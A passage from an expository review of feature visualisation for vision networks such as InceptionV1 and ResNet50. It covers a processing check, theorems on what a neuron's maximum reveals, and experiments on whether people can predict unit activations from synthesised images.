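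The rescaling also magnifies small differences in correlation when the two baselines are close. If they are 0.22 and 0.20, a change of 0.01 in the correlation moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and averaged the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so the broad trend is more reliable than the value at any one layer.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthesised images are processed differently simply because they are unlike the training data. They recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of ImageNet's classes, on which standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate. NINCO has only photographs of things outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class produced activations much more similar to each other than those of synthesised images were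 to those of ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a simple shift in the data can't explain the result, unless the shift is much larger for synthesised images than for NINCO.

It may well be much larger. Both sets consist of photographs, and a synthesised image may lack the properties that photographs share. Pencil sketches or paintings of cats would make a better control, because people recognise them easily although they don't look like photographs. If sketches also scored near 0, the check would mostly be measuring style.

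As it stands, the result is good evidence that InceptionV1 processes these images differently from photographs, but weaker evidence that the images lack whatever raises the class score in photographs.

### Passing the check

Geirhos and colleagues intend the check only as a necessary condition, so a visualisation method that passes it may still be untrustworthy. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If one of its units responds to the grass and not the cow, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but the viewer couldn't tell from it that the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

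Geirhos and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the photographs that excite a unit most would pass. The photograph with both a cougar and wires would also pass, although only the wires excite the neuron.

The check can also miss an adversarial artifact. For example, a change too faint to see could raise the cat score of a cat photograph. It would barely alter the activations in the early layers, and would move those in the later layers towards the activations typical of cats. The altered photograph could therefore score close to 1 on the check.

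This matters for what seems to be the only later published use of the check, in *Feature Accentuation*. Hamblin and colleagues took 1,751 photographs that InceptionV1 had classified correctly, from 50 random classes, and edited each one to raise the score of its class. They then computed the correlation between each edited image and the other photographs of its class, excluding its original. Ordinary visualisations again did poorly. The edited images, which Hamblin and colleagues call "super-natural", had a higher average correlation with photographs of their class than those photographs had with one another.

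An image can beat real photographs in this way by exaggerating what they have in common, as a caricature does. Suppose that half the variance in each photograph's activations follows the class pattern and half is its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If an edit doubles the strength of the class pattern in one of them, the correlation rises to

2 / √(5 × 2) ≈ 0.63

The exaggerated pattern needn't belong to the object. For photographs of cows on grass, adding more grass could work just as well.

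The high scores also result partly from the method itself. The edits began with photographs, which score 1 on average by definition, and the method penalises changes in an early layer. When Hamblin and colleagues removed the penalty, the images became less like natural ones. A very strong penalty kept the network's early-layer responses close to those for photographs but gave worse results in later layers, so a moderate setting worked best.

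Every edit in this experiment aimed at the class that the photograph already belonged to. A harder test would be to edit a photograph towards a different class, for example by adding parts of a school bus to an iguana, and see whether the activations in the middle layers come to resemble those for photographs of school buses.

### Running the check on ResNet50

No one seems to have published results of the check for ResNet50, or for images from MACO, VITAL or a diffusion model. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new visualisation method, and note that other networks may give different results.

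The closest evidence for ResNet50 is a plot of five dog breeds by Görgün and colleagues. Images made with the Fourier method gathered at a single point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the clusters for the correct breeds. But the plot covers only the final feature layer, where VITAL is designed to match the feature maps of real photographs.

A full run would be more informative about VITAL in the layers it doesn't match than in those it does. Even in the matched layers, we can't be sure of the result in advance, because VITAL ignores positions, while the check compares the maps position by position.

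Stable Diffusion images would probably score well on this check, since they look like photographs. But the check is not designed to detect a realistic image with the wrong content, like the cow on the grass.

Applying the check to a neuron in the final feature layer would also require a substitute for the class. One could treat the photographs that excite the neuron most as the "same class" and photographs that barely excite it as the "different class". This works badly for a polysemantic neuron, such as Dreyer and colleagues' neuron that responds to both letters and orcas. The photographs that excite it most would have low similarity to one another, and a good picture of an orca would match only some of them. It would be fairer to compare the picture with the photographs of orcas alone.

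Comparing raw activations would also penalise a picture for leaving out things that usually appear in the photographs, even if the neuron ignores them. Photographs of wires usually include sky and poles, so a picture that shows only wires would lose similarity. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the neuron, as PURE does when it sorts photographs, would reduce this penalty and make the check depend less on whether the picture looks like a photograph.

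### What the maximum leaves open

Even an image that passes every such check is only one example of what activates the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues have also built networks, including versions of ResNet50, whose visualisations do not match the networks' behaviour on photographs. This led them to ask how much could be inferred from even a perfect visualisation.

They treat a neuron as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every possible image, and assume that the visualisation finds its true extremes. The viewer gets four things:

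- x_max, an image with the highest activation
- x_min, an image with the lowest activation
- f_max and f_min, the two activations

The viewer may use any rule to predict from these the activation for every other image. The rule's error is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images.

One rule is to guess the halfway value every time. Proposition 1 gives the largest error this can produce:

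|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The bound is trivial, because the rule uses only the two activations and never looks at the images.

By Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every function f, there is another function f′ with the same four values for which the rule's error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for functions in general and also within narrower families, namely neural networks, networks that minimise the expected error on some set of data, functions made of linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall.

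For example, let x be a number between 0 and 1, such as the amount of wire in a picture. One neuron has the activation f(x) = x. The other, g, stays at 0 until x reaches 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both activations are highest at x = 1, where they equal 1, and lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0. The second neuron's activation is also 0 at every other x up to 0.99, but a visualisation shows only one of these points. A viewer therefore sees the same thing for both neurons and must make the same prediction for both.

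At x = 0.9, the first neuron's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0. If the viewer predicts p, the two errors add up to at least 0.9:

|0.9 − p| + |p − 0| ≥ 0.9

So at least one of the errors is 0.45 or more. The proof uses a slightly more extreme pair of functions. One stays at its minimum until x = 0.5 and then climbs, while the other reaches its maximum by x = 0.5. At x = 0.5 they differ by the whole range, so one error must be at least 0.5, as large as the error from always guessing the middle of the range.

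Theorem 2 covers the easier task of predicting only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again, no rule works for every function in these families. At x = 0.9, the first neuron is closer to its maximum and the second is closer to its minimum, so any answer is wrong for one of them.

Both neurons respond only to wires, so a picture full of wires correctly shows what raises their activation, but it doesn't show how much wire that takes. If the amount of wire in photographs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first neuron would exceed 0.5 for half of them, and the second for one in 200. The maximum shows even less about a function that can both rise and fall. A neuron might reach 1 for a cat and 0.99 for a car, and its maximum would show only the cat.

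### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that a misleading function exists for every rule, but not that training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They do not establish how often training produces such functions.

Theorem 1 covers trained networks, but its proof uses training data chosen to suit the counterexample, with inputs spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. For images, almost all such inputs would look like static. The proof therefore doesn't show that a network trained on photographs would learn the misleading function.

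The theorems don't conflict with experiments in which people did better than chance, because a rule can work for the functions that networks usually learn and still fail for others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that, with the help of synthesised images, participants picked the photograph that excites a unit 82% of the time.

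Yet some real units have the gap that the theorems describe. Examples include Zhou and colleagues' feature for tennis balls and court-like surfaces, and polysemantic neurons. In these cases the maximum is misleading even though nobody designed it to be.

The simplest remedy is to measure activations on more natural images. A single picture with x = 0.9 is enough to tell the two wire neurons apart. The photographs with the highest activations are not enough on their own, because two functions can share their top five or ten images and differ almost everywhere else, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

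Testing on randomly chosen photographs avoids this problem. If someone guesses from a visualisation how much wire the neuron needs, and the guess correctly predicts high or low activation for 950 out of 1,000 random photographs, it will very likely be right for 93% to 97% of further photographs from the same source. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern the worst error over all images, not the average error over photographs. But the visualisation only supplied the guess, and the evidence for it comes from the photographs. On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisations for exploring and forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

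The theorems don't cover the many images that activation maximisation produces on the way to the maximum. A search starting at x = 0.2 climbs steadily on the first wire neuron but can't start on the second, because the gradient there is zero. Recording the activation at every step would distinguish the two. In a real network, though, the record covers a single path, and most of the images along it may be unlike any photograph.

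The processing check uses the activations of earlier layers. These can show that a photograph and a synthesised image excite the neuron through different units, but not what happens for photographs that nobody has tried.

**Known structure.** Knowing what kind of function a neuron computes can help, but the knowledge has to be quite specific. Even a linear function of two pixels can be impossible to recover from its extremes. Take

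f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ − b·x₂ + b, with a + b = 1

where a and b are positive. The maximum is always at (1, 0) and the minimum at (0, 1). At (1, 1) the activation is a, which could be 0.99 or 0.01. The best image shows that the first pixel should be bright and the second dark, but not how much each one matters.

A different limit on the image would reveal the relative weights. If the search can move only a certain distance from its starting point, the change to the image that most increases a linear function is proportional to the function's weights. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the first pixel would change nine times as much as the second. The feature attack follows the gradient in this way, so it would recover the relative weights of a linear neuron, but ResNet50's neurons are not linear over the distances the attack covers. Still, Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make prediction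 from the extremes more reliable for linear functions.

The researchers looked for signs that more linear units are easier to interpret, using 84 units of InceptionV1 and existing data on how well people had understood them. People tended to do better with units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of a search (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores). How far the search strayed from a straight line overall had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

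A limit on how fast the activation can change would help too. If the first wire neuron's activation could never change by more than 1.1 times the change in x, it would have to lie between 0.89 and 0.99 at x = 0.9. Such limits are associated with robustness to adversarial changes, so the extremes of a robust ResNet50 might be more informative than those of a standard one.

For photographs, however, the limit would have to be extremely tight. If a robust neuron's activation could never change by more than a tenth of its range when the image moves by 3, the radius used in training, it would be certain to stay in the upper half of that range for any image within 15 of the one that activates it most. In Tausani and colleagues' tests, two photographs of the same class were typically 143 apart. The limit would therefore guarantee nothing about most photographs, and adversarial training doesn't ensure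 even this limit.

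## Whether people can predict a neuron's response from its images

Experiments can measure how often people who have seen a visualisation of a unit correctly predict its response to new images, though no visualisation can guarantee a correct prediction for every image. Most of these experiments use a task that Borowski and colleagues designed. A participant sees images that excite a unit strongly on one side of the screen, images that excite it least on the other, and two new photographs in the middle. The participant tries to pick the new photograph that also excites the unit strongly.

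The neuron's measured activation determines the right answer, so an attractive picture helps only if it makes clear what the neuron detects. Suppose a realistic picture of a dog excites a neuron that detects wires, but only through a faint pattern. People might rate the picture highly for realism, but it would lead them to wrongly choose a photograph of a dog over one of wires.

With two options, guessing is right 50% of the time. If participants know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the others, their accuracy is

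k + (1 − k)/2

Borowski and colleagues found that participants were 82% accurate with synthesised images. We would see the same accuracy if participants knew the answer in 64% of trials and guessed in the rest, getting half of those right.

### Synthesised images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested units of InceptionV1. They measured a unit's activation as the average over its whole map, as ResNet50 does for its final feature layer. They made the synthesised images with the Fourier recipe and included photographs that excite each unit as a baseline, but the photographs worked better. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. With photographs, they were also more confident when they answered correctly, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

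A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw a single strongly exciting image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 65% if it was synthesised.

The task favours reference photographs over synthesised images in one respect, because the new photographs come from the same extreme end of the same collection as the reference photographs. If cougars appear next to wires in the reference photographs, they will often do so in the new one too, and a participant who wrongly thinks that the unit detects cougars will still choose correctly. A synthesised image that shows only wires gives participants less to match. So the 92% shows that people can recognise more photographs of the same kind, but not that they know which part of a photograph excites the unit.

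### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this more directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants then chose the copy they thought still excited the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so matching whole scenes doesn't help.

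The experiment had five conditions, each with 50 crowd workers who passed the quality checks. Workers were right 67% of the time with synthesised images and 60% with no reference images. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of both image types, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The type of reference image also made little difference when the two first authors took the test.

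As in Fel and colleagues' pilot, people could beat chance from the covered areas alone. A participant might assume that the unit responds to the main object, which is usually near the centre, or that a square over plain sky changes little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends comparing people's predictions with those of people who saw no explanation. Here, the synthesised images improved accuracy by 17 points over guessing but by only about 7 over seeing no references.

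Photographs no longer had an advantage in this task, as we would expect if much of their earlier advantage came from matching scenes. But all the scores are close to the 60% baseline, so the task may be too hard to reveal a difference. Each square covers about 16% of a 224 by 224 image, which is large enough to hide a wire and much of the animal next to it.

### Standard and robust ResNet50

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the original task on nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet50. They picked 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each type of reference image. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and 83% for the standard ResNet50. Synthesised images helped less in all seven networks where the researchers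 tested them. (They left out the two vision transformers because no established method existed for visualising their units.)

People predicted neurons' responses significantly better from synthesised images of the robust ResNet50 than from those of the standard one. They also did better with the robust network's synthesised images than with those of every other network except GoogLeNet. This supports Singla and colleagues' view that robust neurons are easier to visualise, which they had based only on their own impression. The images were made with a version of the Fourier recipe, so adversarial training helped even when an image prior was used. Photographs were much more helpful than synthesised images, even for the robust network.

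Zimmermann and colleagues made each unit's synthesised images as varied as they could while still exciting the unit at least as much as the most activating photograph did. These images still helped people predict the unit's response less than photographs did, so low activation doesn't explain the difference.

Participants also seemed to have trouble judging when a synthesised image was helping them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesised images.

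Very few of these results, if any, concern ResNet50's final feature layer. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random, then a unit within it. They drew from convolution layers, normalisation layers and block outputs, excluding the first convolution. By my count, ResNet50 has about 120 such layers. Only the last one feeds the final feature layer directly, so I would expect fewer than one of the 84 units to come from it. In most of the networks, how well people did with photographs depended little on a layer's depth. This makes it plausible that final-layer neurons would give similar results, but they would still need to be tested.

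### Less extreme photographs

The new photographs in these tests are extreme cases. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs by activation. They set aside the top 180 as possible references and drew the strongly exciting test photographs from the next 20.

The researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet50 and a version trained on captioned images. They first took the strongly exciting photograph from the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 photographs excited the unit more. Accuracy fell steeply with photographs as references and almost to 50% with synthesised images. They then used the 95th and 85th percentiles, where about 64,000 and 192,000 photographs rank higher, but tested only photographs as references, and accuracy kept falling. The units that people had understood best in the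 easy version were not reliably the ones that held up best in the harder versions.

This is a serious problem for synthesised images, since the unit still responds unusually strongly to a photograph in the top 1%. Someone who can't predict that response has learned little about the unit beyond the photographs that activate it most. The theorems on maxima allow for such a gap, and here it appears in ordinary trained networks.

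The harder test could be unfair if moderately exciting photographs activate the unit for a different reason than the references do. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units of GoogLeNet and found that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They conclude that each unit should behave similarly across all the photographs. I don't find this convincing, because a unit that responds to both letters and orcas could have a smooth distribution too. If the references showed only orcas, a participant would have no reason to choose a page of text. The explanation would still have failed, but for a different reason than leaving the participant unsure how much of a feature the unit needs.

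### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. To avoid this cost, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

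Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the references that excite the unit strongly and weakly, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two new photographs. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and the images in E. The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ( α · [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly it approaches 0 or 1. The machine interpretability score of a unit is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

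For example, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in square brackets is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. If the program divides this by the published α of 0.16, p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92, which fits the published range. The program can't be multiplying by α, because similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket is at most 4 and p would be at most 0.66, yet some units score 0.99.

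The score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across network averages. The researchers estimate that even a perfect score would reach only 0.82 across individual units, because with 30 answers per unit, chance typically shifts a unit's measured accuracy by seven to nine points.

They also used the scores to predict how well people would do on untested units. From these, they chose the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet50. In ResNet50, the two groups' scores averaged 0.99 and 0.59. A new group of 236 participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier experiment in between. The 83% average for ResNet50 therefore includes some units that people match almost perfectly and others on which they do little better than guessing.

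Because they didn't have to pay participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the variation came from each network's lowest-scoring units. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Scores started high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth.

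This pattern suggests that neurons in ResNet50's final feature layer may be harder to understand than those slightly earlier. However, wider layers tended to score higher, and no convolutional layer in ResNet50 has more than the 2,048 maps that feed the final feature layer. Anyone with a copy of the network could check this by computing the score for all 2,048 neurons.

A high score doesn't mean a unit is useful to the classifier. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns colours and simple shapes, which people easily recognise, and later replaces them with more complex features.

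The score also has a weakness when used to compare visualisation methods. References score higher if they look like the photographs that excite the unit, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with what the unit responds to. If both contain a cougar and wires, the cougar raises the score even if the unit responds only to the wires. A method such as VITAL, which copies features from patches that excite the unit, could score well for this reason alone. Zimmermann and colleagues mainly use the score with photographs as references, where it compares units rather than visualisation methods.

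### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another way participants can succeed without understanding what the unit detects. If the weakly exciting references show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the participant can choose the other photograph.

To measure the effect, they repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking. These photographs give almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. For a standard ResNet50, 62 participants were still right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For a vision transformer, accuracy was 53.6%.

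The 83% for ResNet50 is therefore 33 points above guessing but only 23 points above what people can achieve by elimination. The vision transformer scored lower in the original experiment, at 80%, but ranks above ResNet50 after this correction. Tests of written descriptions can have a similar problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) showed that many common measures give the same score even after large changes to the concept labels they rely on.

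Elimination may help less with final-layer neurons. Many units in the original experiment came from layers where activations can be negative, so the weakest references may share something that pushes the activation down. A final-layer neuron's activation can't go below zero, and photographs that barely excite it may have nothing in common except that they lack its feature. Testing this would require running the same control on these neurons.

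### Newer visualisations

Few of the newer methods have been tested with this task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that in Fel and colleagues' experiment with MACO, people found the vision transformer's units significantly harder to predict than those of ResNet50 or VGG16. VITAL's study had no group without visualisations. No one seems to have tested whether pictures from DiG-IN, DEXTER or EnergyDPS help people predict activations on new photographs.

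Colin and colleagues propose two tasks to replace the forced choice. Participants see a MACO image and nine photographs that excite the unit, each with a heatmap. They then either click where they expect the unit to respond in a new photograph or describe in words what it detects. They can't answer by elimination because there is no second photograph to rule out.

A click scores 1 at the hottest point of the new photograph's heatmap, 0.5 where the heatmap equals its mean, and 0 at the coldest point. In between, the score depends on the share of pixels with lower values. For example, if the mean is higher than 70% of the pixels and the clicked point is higher than 85%, the click is halfway from the mean to the maximum by this measure and scores 0.75.

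They used these tasks on features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, with 377 participants across the two tasks. The median click score ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 0.86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but agreed least about what those features showed. When the researchers computed the heatmaps with a different method, the click scores fell by 0.06 to 0.14.

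These tasks come closer to testing whether people can tell what excites a unit and where. But every participant saw photographs and heatmaps along with the MACO image, so the results don't show whether the MACO image itself helped. Showing some participants everything except the MACO image would test this. The experiment also didn't include ResNet50.

### How an artifact would affect the answers

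If an adversarial artifact looks like plain noise, participants in a forced-choice experiment learn nothing from it and do no better than people who saw no image. If it looks like a realistic dog but excites a wire neuron through a faint pattern, participants may do worse than people who saw no image. The experiment can therefore reveal the most misleading kind of image, provided that the researchers report each neuron separately. If participants are right 90% of the time for four neurons out of five and 10% of the time for the fifth, the 74% average hides the neuron whose images mislead them.

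Participants can also choose the right photograph without noticing the artifact. Suppose a synthesised image shows wires and also contains a faint pattern that accounts for half the activation. Participants will see the wires and correctly choose the photograph with wires. But their success doesn't show how much of the synthesised image's activation came from the wires, and the pattern could still change the network's prediction if someone added it to a photograph.

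Conversely, participants can fail to predict a neuron's response even when its images contain no artifacts. If the neuron responds to the kind of faint but predictive pattern that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a faithful image will look like noise to participants, who will have to guess.
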